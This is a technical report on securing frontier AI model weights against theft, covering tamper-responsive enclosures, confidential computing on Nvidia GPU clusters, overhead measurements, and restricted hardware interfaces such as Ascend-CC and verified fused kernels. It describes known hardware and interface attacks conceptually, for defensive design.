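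In a fault injection attack, the attacker disturbs the chip at a chosen instant, with a dip in the supply voltage, an electromagnetic pulse or a laser, so that it makes an error. The most useful error is a skipped check that lets a root of trust accept firmware it should have rejected. In 2021, a team at the Technical University of Berlin used voltage faults to run its own code on the security processor in AMD server chips. Encrypting HBM offers little protection against such attacks, because a processor running hostile firmware may decrypt the weights for it. To defend against fault injection, designers repeat important checks, run them on duplicate circuits and add sensors for abnormal voltage.

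*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* rates attacks on memory as generally easier than fault injection. On an accelerator, fault injection may be easier, because the power lines run across an accessible circuit board while the memory wires are inside the package. A vendor that focuses on HBM encryption could therefore leave the easier attack open.

### Enclosures that detect tampering

Thiergart and colleagues ask for tamper protection around both the compute cores and the memory. The best-known examples are IBM's 4758 cryptographic card and its successors, which are hardware security modules. A mesh of fine conductors, encased in resin, surrounds the circuits, and a battery powers the detection circuit when the card has no other supply. If someone drills or cuts through the mesh, the detection circuit erases the keys. Sensors also detect extreme cold and radiation, either of which can make a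 memory chip retain data after an attempt to erase it.

The same design on an accelerator would have far more to erase. Overwriting all of Rubin's HBM takes at least 13 milliseconds at full speed, and the chip has to keep working under attack for that whole time. If the HBM is encrypted, the circuit has to erase only a key of a few dozen bytes. Memory encryption and tamper response therefore belong in the same design, although a vendor could sell encryption first.

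An enclosure also doesn't protect against attacks through the device's normal interface. In 2001, researchers at Cambridge extracted keys from an IBM 4758 by sending it permitted commands in a combination its designers had not foreseen. The enclosure's mesh didn't detect the attack because it involved no physical tampering.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, adapted the idea to AI accelerators. Their proposal, flexHEG, has a different main purpose, which is to let a developer or country prove what it has or has not computed, for instance under a treaty. An auditable processor would monitor the accelerator, and a secure enclosure would surround both.

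Petrie and Aarne distinguish two kinds of enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure leaves signs of intrusion that an inspector can find later. They consider this enough for verifying past computation, because a country that opened many devices would be caught. A tamper-responsive enclosure permanently disables the accelerator during the intrusion, before the attacker can reach its keys or bypass its rules. They want this stronger version for promises about future use, which an owner might otherwise break openly.

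Protecting weights requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, because evidence of an intrusion doesn't recover a stolen copy. But the response can be milder than flexHEG's. The accelerator's owner wants to protect the weights and has no reason to defeat the enclosure, so the enclosure can erase the keys without destroying the hardware.

Petrie and Aarne also compare building the protection into the accelerator with adding it afterwards. Built-in protection leaves an attacker less to attack, but it requires the manufacturer's cooperation, and they estimate that protected accelerators would take about four to eight years to replace unprotected ones in frontier development. A retrofitted enclosure could be ready sooner and fit several makes of chip, but an attacker might find it easier to separate from the accelerator. It would also leave the manufacturer's key storage unchanged, so a flaw like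 the one in AMD's fuse controller would remain.

### Sealing, cooling and repair

Heat is a severe constraint on any enclosure. The 4758 was a PCI card, and a PCI slot supplies at most 25 watts. A Blackwell accelerator draws around 1,000 watts, and resin and mesh would trap the heat. Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that works with both air and liquid cooling and adds little thermal resistance. A liquid-cooled metal plate could form one wall, but the designer would then have to detect drilling through the plate and protect the joint where it meets the mesh.

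Temperature sensors could also trigger false alarms. If the cooling fails across a hall, thousands of enclosures could erase their keys at once. The operator would lose the work since the last saved copy and have to load new keys into every device. With flexHEG's permanent response, the same accident could destroy the cluster.

Even isolated false alarms matter in a large cluster. If every thousand devices produced one a year, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have about two a week. Petrie and Aarne ask for such errors to be rare and suggest, as a rough guess, that the whole system should add no more than 1 or 2 percent to costs in ordinary circumstances, or 20 percent if leaders strongly backed the scheme. A laboratory defending against top-priority state operations might pay 20 percent, but a supplier hoping to sell the same enclosure to ordinary cloud customers would have to aim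 for 1 or 2 percent.

The need for repairs conflicts with sealing the hardware. Nvidia made the switch trays in its Rubin racks removable while the rack is running, so that technicians can replace a part without stopping the work. If an enclosure surrounded the whole rack, every such replacement would breach it, and the system would first have to erase the keys for all 72 accelerators. Sealing each accelerator separately limits the effects of a breach to one device, but leaves the connections between accelerators outside the seals, so they need their own encryption.

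Petrie and Aarne suggest either allowing regular maintenance or designing the system to tolerate some broken hardware. Nvidia's racks already support part of the second approach, because they can keep running with trays missing and route traffic around a failed switch. An operator could leave dead parts in place until a scheduled shutdown, then erase the keys, open the enclosure under guard, replace all the failed parts, and seal and test the enclosure again before loading new keys.

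If 5 percent of accelerators failed each year, a cluster of 100,000 would need 5,000 spares annually, or nearly 14 a day. Returning the failed accelerators to the factory would give shippers and repair staff physical access to the identity keys still in their fuses. Destroying them on site is safer, but it also destroys the evidence the manufacturer needs to find out why they failed.

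## Protecting weights across thousands of accelerators

A frontier model trains on thousands of accelerators, and its weights also pass through storage, host processors, cables and switches. An attacker can target whichever of these is least protected. Even perfect memory encryption on every accelerator would leave the weights readable wherever another component has to decrypt them.

The table follows the weights through a cluster of eight-GPU servers with Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, assuming that every protection works as designed.

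| Stage | Where the weights are readable | Role of the host |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Nowhere, as long as the key is safe | Handles only encrypted files |
| Key release | Nowhere yet, but the key is in the host's protected area | Must attest before the key server answers |
| Loading | Host's protected area | Decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator |
| Computation | Accelerator, including its HBM unless the chip encrypts it | Sends commands |
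| Traffic within a server | Nowhere on Blackwell; on the wires between H100s | Sets up the connections |
| Traffic between servers | Protected areas of both hosts | Relays all of it |
| Checkpointing | Host's protected area | Collects the data, encrypts them and sends them to storage |

### From storage to the accelerator

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), gives a detailed public design for the first three stages. The design assumes an attacker controls everything outside the protected areas, including the host's operating system and the storage. It covers only inference and does not address the links between accelerators.

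The weights are encrypted before they reach storage, and a key server holds the key. To load the model, a program in a protected area creates a temporary key pair and sends the server an attestation containing the public key. The server checks the attestation, encrypts the weights' key with that public key and sends it back. Only the attested program can decrypt the reply, so the host can pass it along without gaining access to the weights' key.

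A cloud provider's own key server is the most convenient option, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the server's access policy and get the key. A developer can run its own server instead, but then has to secure the connection to it and write the code that checks attestations. The remaining option is to run the key server inside the protected area, so that the key never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 to mean that developers effectively have to do this. Such a server is awkward to build because some protected areas have no permanent storage, so it may have to run without interruption and keep its keys in encrypted memory.

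The requirement is even harder to meet in a cluster, because thousands of machines need the same weights. Either one protected area must span all of them, or the machines must pass the key to each other after checking each other's attestations. Under the SL5 rule against key recovery, a power failure that stopped every copy of the key server would also make the stored model permanently unreadable. A cluster therefore needs several copies of the key server on separate power supplies.

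The weights can then reach the accelerator in two ways. Either the accelerator obtains the key itself and the host only forwards encrypted data, or a program in the host's protected area decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator. Nvidia's products work the second way. According to Nvidia, an H100 opens an encrypted session with the driver in the host's protected area. The weights' safety therefore depends on the host's memory encryption, which the interposer attacks of 2025 defeated. An accelerator that obtained its own key would avoid this weakness, so buyers should ask vendors for that feature.

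### The link between host and accelerator

An accelerator connected over PCIe normally reads and writes the host's memory directly, but protected areas of memory block this access. Nvidia's software therefore uses "bounce buffers", areas of unprotected memory where the host or accelerator writes encrypted data for the other to read.

The detour slows data transfer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports speeds of about 10 GB/s on Nvidia's B200, because a single processor core does the encryption for each GPU. In another test, the encrypted link ran at 3.5 GB/s, compared with 51.6 GB/s without encryption. At those speeds, loading a one-terabyte model into eight accelerators at once would take 13 to 36 seconds instead of about 2.

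The delay would have little effect on a service that loads one model and keeps it running, but it matters much more for a service that keeps switching models. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, swapped several models in and out of one H100 and got 45 to 70 percent more throughput with confidential computing turned off.

Three standards are meant to remove the detour. SPDM lets the host verify a device's identity and agree on keys with it. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts PCIe traffic in hardware and detects any changes to it. TDISP defines how a device joins and leaves a protected area, so that the area can safely give the device direct access to memory. The host's processor needs matching features, which Intel calls TDX Connect and AMD calls SEV-TIO, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *GPU Confidential Computing Secures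 AI Workloads*. Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system.

IDE protects data only on the link between the host and the accelerator. The data are still readable at both ends, so the host's processor remains in the trusted computing base. elsiejang1 also points out that SEV-TIO does not make up for the lack of a protected area on AMD's Instinct accelerators.

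### Traffic between accelerators

An attacker who intercepts traffic between accelerators could learn different things depending on how the developer divides the work. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several accelerators, which exchange intermediate results. Someone who collected enough matching inputs and outputs of a layer could in principle calculate its weights. Under data parallelism, each accelerator has a full copy of the model, and the accelerators exchange gradients, which show how the weights should change. A thief with an older copy of the model might use the gradients to keep it up to date.

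Fully sharded training exposes the weights most. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how each accelerator stores one slice of the model and collects the other slices when it needs them. The weights therefore cross the links between accelerators at every training step, and an attacker could copy them from an unencrypted link without attacking a chip.

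The H100 was designed mainly to work alone in confidential mode. According to ACM Queue, a firewall stops other GPUs from reaching its protected memory over NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between accelerators. For larger models, Nvidia added a mode called Protected PCIe, in which one protected virtual machine controls eight GPUs and the four switches between them, as described in Nvidia's release notes. This mode does not encrypt NVLink traffic, according to a reply on Nvidia's developer forum in the thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*

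Blackwell has encryption hardware for NVLink, but customers had to wait for software to turn it on. One user reported that NVLink didn't appear at all in a protected virtual machine with eight GPUs. Encryption worked only after a later driver release. A development plan should allow for a delay between a chip's delivery and the time its security features work.

When accelerators in different servers exchange data, network cards normally read the accelerators' memory directly, a method called GPUDirect RDMA. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential computing blocks this method, so data must pass through both servers' host processors and the slow PCIe path to get from one accelerator to the other.

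The encrypted host link would remain a bottleneck even if the network were encrypted. Nvidia's DOCA software can encrypt network traffic at up to 800 Gb/s (100 GB/s), according to Techedt's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. That is ten times what the encrypted host link carried in the B200 tests. If an accelerator had to send 10 GB at every training step, the host link alone would take a second each time. Direct transfers would require the network card to join the protected area through TDISP, which would add the card to the trusted computing base.

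### Checkpoints

During training, the cluster regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the weights and the other data it needs to resume after a failure. Common training methods save about 14 bytes per weight, so a model with a trillion weights produces a 14-terabyte checkpoint. If 100,000 accelerators share this evenly, each sends 140 MB, which the encrypted host link can carry in well under a second.

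Managing the keys is harder than encrypting the data. Each checkpoint contains the complete model, and its key must survive the failure of any machine that helped write it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that ciphers limit how much data one key can safely encrypt, and that weights are large enough to reach those limits. AES-GCM, the usual cipher, can encrypt at most about 69 GB in one message, so a 14 TB checkpoint must be split into more than 200 messages.

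Old checkpoints are worth stealing even when encrypted, because a thief can keep them until someone obtains the key or breaks the cipher. If each checkpoint has its own key, the operator can destroy that key when the checkpoint is no longer needed. Keys stolen later would then decrypt only the few checkpoints still in use.

### Protection for a GPU, a server and a rack

Nvidia now offers confidential computing for single GPUs, servers and whole racks. According to Super Protocol (2026), an eight-GPU Blackwell server can run as one protected group or be split into groups of one, two or four GPUs. For the newer Rubin generation, Nvidia advertises the first protected area that covers a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that this rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 host processors, encrypts every internal connection.

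Larger protected areas reduce the traffic that has to take the slow route. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators has 12,500 protected areas if each is an eight-GPU server, but only 1,389 if each is a 72-GPU rack. Even with rack-scale products, traffic between racks still needs a protected network.

Nvidia also offers "Confidential Bare Metal", which runs without the virtual machine. Super Protocol dates the announcement of support for existing Grace Blackwell racks to October 2026. It also notes that tenants must build and harden the host's operating system and all the software above it. A laboratory that owns its machines may be able to do this, but it then has to trust all of that code.

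Google offers H100s in protected virtual machines based on Intel's TDX, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). A Google representative said at an October 2025 workshop that more demand might put confidential computing for the company's own TPUs on the roadmap, elsiejang1 reports. Amazon can require a machine to attest its software before decrypting the weights, but its Nitro Enclaves have historically run only on the host's CPU.

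### Measured slowdowns

Estimates of how much throughput confidential computing takes from inference on one accelerator range from almost nothing to more than half. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found losses below 7 percent for most typical queries. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured losses of 4 to 8 percent. But *EnclaveX* (2026) reports losses of 35 to 63 percent for a small Llama model.

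Asad and Grunseid's experiments explain much of this range. Each command the host sends to a B200 takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. Serving software that issues 185 commands for each step of an answer therefore adds more than 2 milliseconds to that step, while software that bundles the commands adds very little. Confidential mode also makes the GPU wait while the host reads back each new token, unless the developer has changed the software to read tokens back in the background.

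| Study | Hardware | Model and workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 | Several language models, typical queries | Under 7% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Language model inference | 4–8% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Several models, swapped in and out | 31–41% |
| *EnclaveX* | Confidential GPU with Intel host | Llama 3.1 8B, inference | 35–63% |
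| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, unmodified serving software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | Usually about 1% or less; 6.5% at worst |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), long answers | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Same model, short answers | 14% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training a 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit numbers | 13% |
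| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training the same model, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

Nvidia's claim in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* of 98 percent of normal performance is therefore believable for well-configured inference. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low overhead figures, but they publish unfavourable results too. They measured only speed and did not test whether the protection works.

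Encryption slows training more because the accelerators exchange more data. It reduced NVLink bandwidth by 11 to 18 percent in direct transfers between GPUs. The paper reports a 10 percent loss for two common group operations, but the losses calculated from its measurements are 16 and 13 percent. Small messages slow down the most, with their delay rising from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

The paper's headline range of 10 to 13 percent for training leaves out the 8-bit result of 24 percent. That figure may be closer to the overhead developers would see, since they increasingly use 8-bit numbers to save time and memory. But the 8-bit run may have been poorly tuned, because it was slower than the 16-bit run even without encryption. To make up the lost speed on a 100,000-accelerator cluster, a laboratory would need about 13,000 more accelerators at 13 percent overhead and 24,000 at 24 percent.

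Earlier results for training were far worse. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-2-XL, a small model by current standards, trained 41.6 times slower with encryption on four GPUs. They had to imitate Nvidia's encryption in software because suitable drivers weren't available, so Blackwell's hardware has made that figure outdated. Combining many small messages into fewer large ones reduced the slowdown to about 3 times, and should also help with hardware encryption.

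Published measurements appear to cover at most eight accelerators in one server. Asad and Grunseid left traffic between servers out of their study, and Lee and colleagues expect encryption on the host's processor to become the main bottleneck for that traffic. The 13 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for a run on thousands of accelerators, because most of the traffic would take a different route. Two eight-GPU servers would be enough for a first measurement, so this is one of the cheapest gaps for a funder to close.

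### Forty-seven interruptions a day

Large clusters fail often enough that recovery has to be part of the security design. Meta's training run for Llama 3 in 2024 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or 7.8 a day. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 47 a day, or one every half hour. Newer hardware may be more or less reliable, but the estimate is plausible. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, states that hardware in AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt an entire training run.

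If all 100,000 accelerators in a cluster had to attest again after each of 47 daily interruptions, the key server would handle 4.7 million requests a day. At 1,000 requests a second, attestation would take 100 seconds per restart and leave the whole cluster idle for 78 minutes a day, about 5 percent of its time. If only a replaced eight-GPU server had to attest after each interruption, the key server would handle 376 requests a day. The surviving machines therefore need to keep their keys while the training job restarts.

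A replacement GPU also needs keys for its links to other GPUs. In the scheme that Lee and colleagues describe, each pair of GPUs shares a key, so replacing one GPU in a rack of 72 would require 71 new keys. Software has to set up these keys without human approval, because people asked to approve 47 restarts a day would soon approve them without looking. People can more usefully approve the rules, such as which machines may join and which firmware those machines may run.

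Failures also put pressure on engineers to turn protection off. Confidential mode disables the GPU's detailed timing and profiling tools because they could leak secrets, but engineers use them to diagnose faults. An attacker might cause failures deliberately so that engineers switch a machine to debug mode. The key server must not release keys to any machine in that mode, and engineers have to reproduce faults with dummy weights.

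Attackers could also exploit the hardware used for remote repair. Guo and Tomlinson describe the baseboard management controller, a small processor on each server's motherboard that lets administrators restart the machine and change its firmware independently of the operating system. Operators need it after a crash, but an attacker who controls it can install altered firmware. Attestation should reveal the change, provided the key server has an accurate list of approved versions. Old versions with known flaws must be removed from that list promptly, or an attacker could reinstall one and receive the key.

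### Tests for a cluster

A laboratory could run the following tests with dummy weights that contain a recognizable pattern:

- Testers tap every kind of link during loading, training and checkpointing, and find no trace of the pattern.
- Testers control one host's operating system and management controller for several weeks, and recover neither weights nor keys.
- Testers try to join the cluster with an accelerator missing from the inventory, a machine in debug mode, outdated firmware and a copied attestation key. The key server refuses each one.
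- Testers extract every secret from one machine, and can read only that machine's share of the model.
- Operators disable machines at random 47 times a day for a week, then cut the power to the whole hall. Training resumes each time without anyone handling a key or turning off protection.
- Operators run the same job with protection on and off on 8, 72, 1,000 and 10,000 accelerators, and the slowdown stays within budget.

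An H100 cluster would fail the link test because of its NVLink connections. For newer hardware, the hardest requirement may be limiting the damage from one captured machine, because fully sharded training sends every machine the rest of the model piece by piece. A thief who kept a captured machine running could collect those pieces, so the cluster has to detect the intrusion and cut the machine off within one training step.

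## Limiting what can be computed on the weights

Encryption and attestation determine which machines and programs receive the weights, but a program that has them can also leak them. To prevent this, RAND proposed a device in 2024 for production use that would run a model but be unable to release its weights. It would be a hardware security module (HSM) with an interface made for machine learning.

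The device would allow only inference and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples). Hardware has to enforce these limits, because signed software could still contain a flaw. RAND considered this far more robust than anything else in its report, because people could reach the weights only through a few predetermined operations. It expected all production models to run in such devices, but knew of no existing implementation.

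### How permitted commands betray a key

An HSM uses cryptographic keys on behalf of a host computer without revealing the keys to it. *API Attacks* describes a typical request, in which a bank's server sends the HSM a customer's account number and encrypted PIN, and the HSM returns only whether the PIN is correct.

Early devices had too little protected memory for all of a bank's keys. The devices kept a few master keys inside and gave the host the others in encrypted form (Bond and Anderson, 2001, *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems*). The host passed a key back whenever the device needed to use it. Each key's type determined which commands would accept it.

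Visa's security module, a widely copied design from the 1980s, had a command for combining two shares of a key, which different people carried to each new cash machine. The command used exclusive-or, which gives zero when both inputs are the same, so a programmer at the bank could supply one share twice and obtain a valid key of all zeros. Another permitted command would then encrypt the bank's PIN key under the zero key. The programmer could decrypt the result on an ordinary computer and calculate any customer's PIN.

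Bond and Anderson found another attack with a program that mapped how each command could turn one type of data into another, then searched chains of commands for dangerous results. The module treated PIN keys and cash-machine keys as the same type. An attacker could therefore get a customer's PIN by entering the account number as if it were a communications key and asking the module to encrypt it for a cash machine, but supplying the PIN key in place of the cash machine's key.

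Every command in these attacks worked as designed. Bond and Anderson also broke the interface of the IBM 4758, which had about 150 commands, some kept for compatibility with older products. Anderson notes in *Security Engineering* that the 4758 was the first commercial product to pass evaluation at the highest level of tamper resistance the US government then set. According to Finextra's *students crack bank security systems*, a US agency validated the physical security of such devices but not their software. A funder who pays only for a tamper-resistant enclosure around an accelerator could repeat that mistake.

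### Composition attacks on accelerators

The host commands an accelerator to copy data in, run kernels (small programs that perform steps such as a matrix multiplication) and copy the results out. An attacker can combine individually authorized operations to extract data, which Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack. Current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this, according to the draft's *Security Architecture Overview*. Requiring signed code doesn't prevent these attacks, because the attacker runs only signed code.

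Some of these combinations are very simple. RAND gives the example of a function that reads one weight by its position, which an attacker can call repeatedly until it has all of them. A host could also tell the accelerator that the model's answer will be at the address where the weights are stored, and receive the weights instead. Even if the host is forbidden to copy the weights, it can multiply them by the identity matrix, which leaves them unchanged and writes them to wherever results go.

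The number of possible sequences grows quickly with the number of commands. Five commands can form 125 sequences of three, while 150 commands can form about 3.4 million, before counting the different data each command could receive.

Bond and Anderson's search method would need adapting for accelerators. A bank's rule is that nobody may learn the PIN key, and a program can check for violations. An accelerator's useful output always depends on the weights, so its rule has to distinguish the model's answer from everything else that could be calculated from the weights. Research should probably start by defining that rule precisely.

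Some systems protect only part of the model, running the most sensitive layers in a protected area and the rest on an ordinary accelerator. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out that this gives incomplete protection and underuses the accelerator.

### Ascend-CC

Thiergart and colleagues name two promising remedies. One is a research design by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *Ascend-CC*, who modified the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator so that it protects a model without trusting the host. Nvidia's confidential computing needs a protected area on the host's processor, but here the trusted computing base is the accelerator alone. The process has six steps:

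1. The model's owner and the user each agree on a secret key with the chip, which proves its identity and firmware version using a key built in at the factory.
2. The owner encrypts the weights and the kernels, and computes an authentication code over the kernels in their correct order.
3. The host copies the encrypted files to the chip and queues the tasks, each of which points to a kernel.
4. When the host gives the command to run, the chip cuts off the host's access to the model, the data and the task queue.
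5. The chip checks the queued tasks and the kernels against the authentication codes, and stops if the host has added, removed or reordered anything.
6. The chip decrypts the weights, runs the model and encrypts the answer with the user's key. Only then can the host read the area that contains the answer.

The weights stay locked until the session ends, and the chip erases each input before accepting the next. It also rejects debugging commands, such as requests to inspect memory. The design needs no new hardware, so other vendors could try it on chips that already have a suitable root of trust. Dhar and colleagues expect it to work on GPUs and TPUs that process a queue of tasks.

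The measured slowdown was small for realistic inputs. With an input of 2,000 tokens, inference slowed by 0.91 percent on a model with 125 million weights and by 0.028 percent on one with 8 billion. With only 50 tokens, the small model slowed by 16 percent, because the fixed work of checking and encrypting was large compared with the computation. Loading the small model took 50 to 71 percent longer. The chip decrypted at up to 6.1 GB/s, so filling its 32 GB of memory, which happens only once per session, would take at least 5 seconds.

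Dhar and colleagues got these results in a much easier setting than a frontier service, running one query at a time on models with at most 13 billion weights. A one-terabyte model would need at least 32 of these chips, and the check on the task sequence would have to cover the transfers between them.

The evidence for security is weaker than the evidence for performance. Dhar and colleagues give an informal security analysis, not a proof, and exclude side channels and theft through the model's answers. The weights are also unencrypted in the chip's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) while the model runs.

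The sequence check may also have a gap. It covers which kernels run and in what order, but Dhar and colleagues describe no similar check on the addresses of the data each kernel reads, which are also part of a task. An attacker who controlled the host and had a customer's key might be able to point a permitted kernel at the wrong matrix and receive weights as an encrypted answer. Anyone building on the design should authenticate the whole task, including these addresses.

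### Verified fused kernels

The other remedy gives the host fewer operations to combine. An accelerator normally runs a model as a long series of kernels, each of which reads its input from memory and writes its result back. A fused kernel does several of these steps in one program and writes out only the final result. Engineers already fuse kernels to make models faster. For security, the developer would permit only fused kernels and verify that none of them can leak the weights, alone or in combination.

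In the ideal case, a single kernel takes a prompt and returns the next token. Any sequence of commands is then a sequence of prompts, so an attacker on the host learns no more than a customer could. A real service needs other kernels too, such as those for different batch sizes and for exchanging intermediate results between accelerators, and each addition creates new combinations to check.

To verify a kernel, engineers would have to prove that it computes only the model's function, writes only to its output area and leaves no data that another kernel could read. The last two properties are probably easier to prove, because they mostly concern memory addresses and a kernel's loops tend to be regular. The proof also has to apply to the machine code that runs, since a compiler could introduce a leak.

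Thiergart and colleagues note that a developer can take this route without involving the accelerator's vendor, although it may make implementation more complex. This advantage is limited because fused kernels protect the weights only if something stops the host from running other kernels, and on Nvidia's Blackwell that check depends on the host's protected area. Ascend-CC forces the host to follow the owner's sequence but does not show that the sequence is harmless. A serious design would therefore combine fused kernels with an enforced sequence.

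### Inference, fine-tuning, training and interpretability

Both remedies are best suited to inference, because the service repeats the same few operations, which the owner can approve in advance. An attacker could still steal the weights through the model's answers. RAND's experts disagreed about this, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible, and researchers have already recovered the final layer of some OpenAI models through ordinary access. That layer produces the logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token. RAND would let the interface return either tokens or logits. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a token contains about 2 bytes of information and a full set of two-byte logits contains 200,000 bytes, so a cautious designer would return only tokens.

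Fine-tuning is riskier because the user influences the computation. It uses a loss function, which measures how far the model's output is from the desired one. If researchers can supply any loss function, one of them can write a function that ignores the output and returns a weight. The device therefore has to offer a fixed set of loss functions.

RAND suggests an interface in which trusted researchers send numbers into the model and get back the final layer's outputs, then send in gradients for that layer and get back the gradients of the inputs. Even this can expose the weights in simple cases. If a layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, an input of a single 1 followed by zeros returns the matrix's first column. Repeating this for each column would reveal all 100 million weights of a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs in 10,000 queries. Recovering the weights of a full model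 is much harder, but nobody has shown how many queries are safe.

RAND wants weight extraction to be impossible within the number of requests a device would normally handle in its lifetime. Hardware could enforce a limit on requests. Bond and Anderson describe prepaid electricity vending machines whose protected counter stops sales at a credit limit until the distributor authorizes more. A device holding model weights could count fine-tuning requests in the same way.

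The device also needs a way to save the fine-tuned weights, presumably by encrypting them and sending them to the host. A command of this kind made Visa's module insecure. If an attacker could make the device encrypt the export with a key the attacker knows, the attacker could decrypt the new weights.

Limiting computation in this way is poorly suited to training for now. Engineers change the training code often, and every change would need a new approval, although the sequence of operations repeats for weeks and should otherwise be easy to authenticate. The check would also have to span thousands of accelerators and keep working when some of them fail. Dhar and colleagues state that the training workflow stays the same under Ascend-CC, but they measured only inference. RAND left training to the isolated network, so the finished weights would have to go into the devices before leaving that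 network.

Interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, conflicts most directly with limits on what can be computed on the weights. Researchers need to read values inside the model and keep writing new code to do it. Ascend-CC blocks this kind of inspection, and a fused kernel never writes out most of the intermediate values. Approving a kernel that exports them would be dangerous, because they can reveal the weights just as intercepted traffic between accelerators can. RAND notes that popular interpretability and debugging software gives full access to the weights and so meets none of RAND's conditions for a safe interface.

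Thiergart and colleagues place this research inside the weight enclaves, where all code must pass tests and be signed before it runs. Reviewers would repeatedly have to judge unfamiliar research code, some of which could legitimately read every weight, so the protection has to come mainly from the isolated room and the limits on what leaves it. A weight device can secure the service that customers use, but a laboratory would still need an enclave for its research.

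### A prototype worth paying for

Ascend-CC is probably at technology readiness level 4 for protecting weights against a hostile host, since its parts work together on a real chip in a laboratory. A level 6 prototype would serve a model with several hundred billion weights to many users at once, on at least eight accelerators. It should use a model whose weights are already public, so that a leak would do no harm and testers could check any weights they recovered against the originals.

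The builders would publish the complete list of permitted operations, a definition of a leak and a machine-checked proof that no sequence of those operations causes one. Testers would get the full documentation, several customer accounts and control of the host for some months. They should begin with known tricks, such as pointing the output at the weights, multiplying by the identity matrix, reordering tasks and swapping the data a kernel reads. A separate team with only customer accounts would try to reconstruct the same model from its answers. The prototype passes if control of the host gives the testers no advantage over that team.

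Partway through the project, the builders should have to add support for a new model design and repeat the proof. Bond and Anderson called the steady growth of functions "one of the great enemies of security", and a frontier developer would want new functions with almost every model. If each addition takes months to verify, engineers will press for exceptions. Fine-tuning can wait for a later version, which would have a request budget and an export command and would need the same tests.

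## Checking that a chip does only what it should

A proof that no sequence of permitted commands leaks the weights applies to a chip only if the chip carries out those commands as its designers intended. It might not if the design contains a mistake, the factory made something other than the design, or someone swapped the chip on its way to the data center. Each possibility needs its own check, because even excellent evidence about the design doesn't show that the installed chip matches it.

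### Proving that a key cannot leak

One example is a small circuit with a key register, a status register, a debug bit and a lock bit. Its output shows the status register when the debug bit is 0 and the key register when it is 1, so that engineers can test the chip before anyone loads a real key. Loading a key sets the lock bit, and debugging cannot be turned on while that bit is set. Only a reset clears the lock bit, and it also wipes the key. Nothing copies the key into the status register.

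The engineers want to prove that the output never depends on the key. They describe two copies of the circuit that receive the same commands but hold different keys, so any difference in output means the key has leaked. A program called a solver searches for commands that produce a difference. Here it finds that turning on debugging and then loading the key produces one, because the lock takes effect only after the debug bit is already 1. Testers who checked only that the lock blocks debugging would have missed this.

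The engineers fix the circuit so that loading a key also clears the debug bit. The solver can now prove that whenever the register holds a key, the lock bit is 1 and the debug bit is 0. This is true after a reset, because the register holds no key. Loading a key keeps it true, and the chip then rejects the only command that could make it false. The proof therefore covers command sequences of any length.

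Because the solver compares the outputs at every clock cycle, the proof also rules out leaks through timing. It doesn't cover leaks through power use, and it assumes that the lock bit stays set, so an attacker could still flip that bit with a voltage fault. A useful chip must also encrypt data with its key, and the encrypted output depends on the key, so the engineers have to write an exception for that output. A careless exception could let the key leak.

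Even experts make mistakes in specifications. Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs in libcrux, a library of formally verified cryptographic code. In one of them, the specification itself used the wrong rounding, so proving that the code matched it would not show that the code was correct. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with the library's developer, but the code is open for others to check.

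Proofs prevent the errors they cover. The seL4 project cites a study from about 2011 in which researchers spent roughly six processor-years trying to make CompCert, a formally verified compiler, produce wrong code. They failed, although they had found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

### What seL4's proof cost

The effort that verification takes is best documented for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its developers at Trustworthy Systems, an Australian research group, verified 7,500 of its 8,700 lines of C. The proof, written by hand and checked by a computer, was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 for each verified line of code. Design, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years.

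The group spent 12 of those years proving the kernel and 10 on general frameworks that other projects could reuse, according to slides from NICTA (2009), its host institute at the time. The team estimated that repeating the work would take 6 person-years, compared with 4 to 6 for building such a kernel by traditional engineering. Testing had found 16 bugs, and the proof work found another 160 in the C code and about 300 in the design and specification.

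The developers also had to keep the proof up to date. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) described seL4's proof as the only one on this scale that had stayed current while the software changed over almost a decade. An accelerator vendor would face the same work with every new generation of chip.

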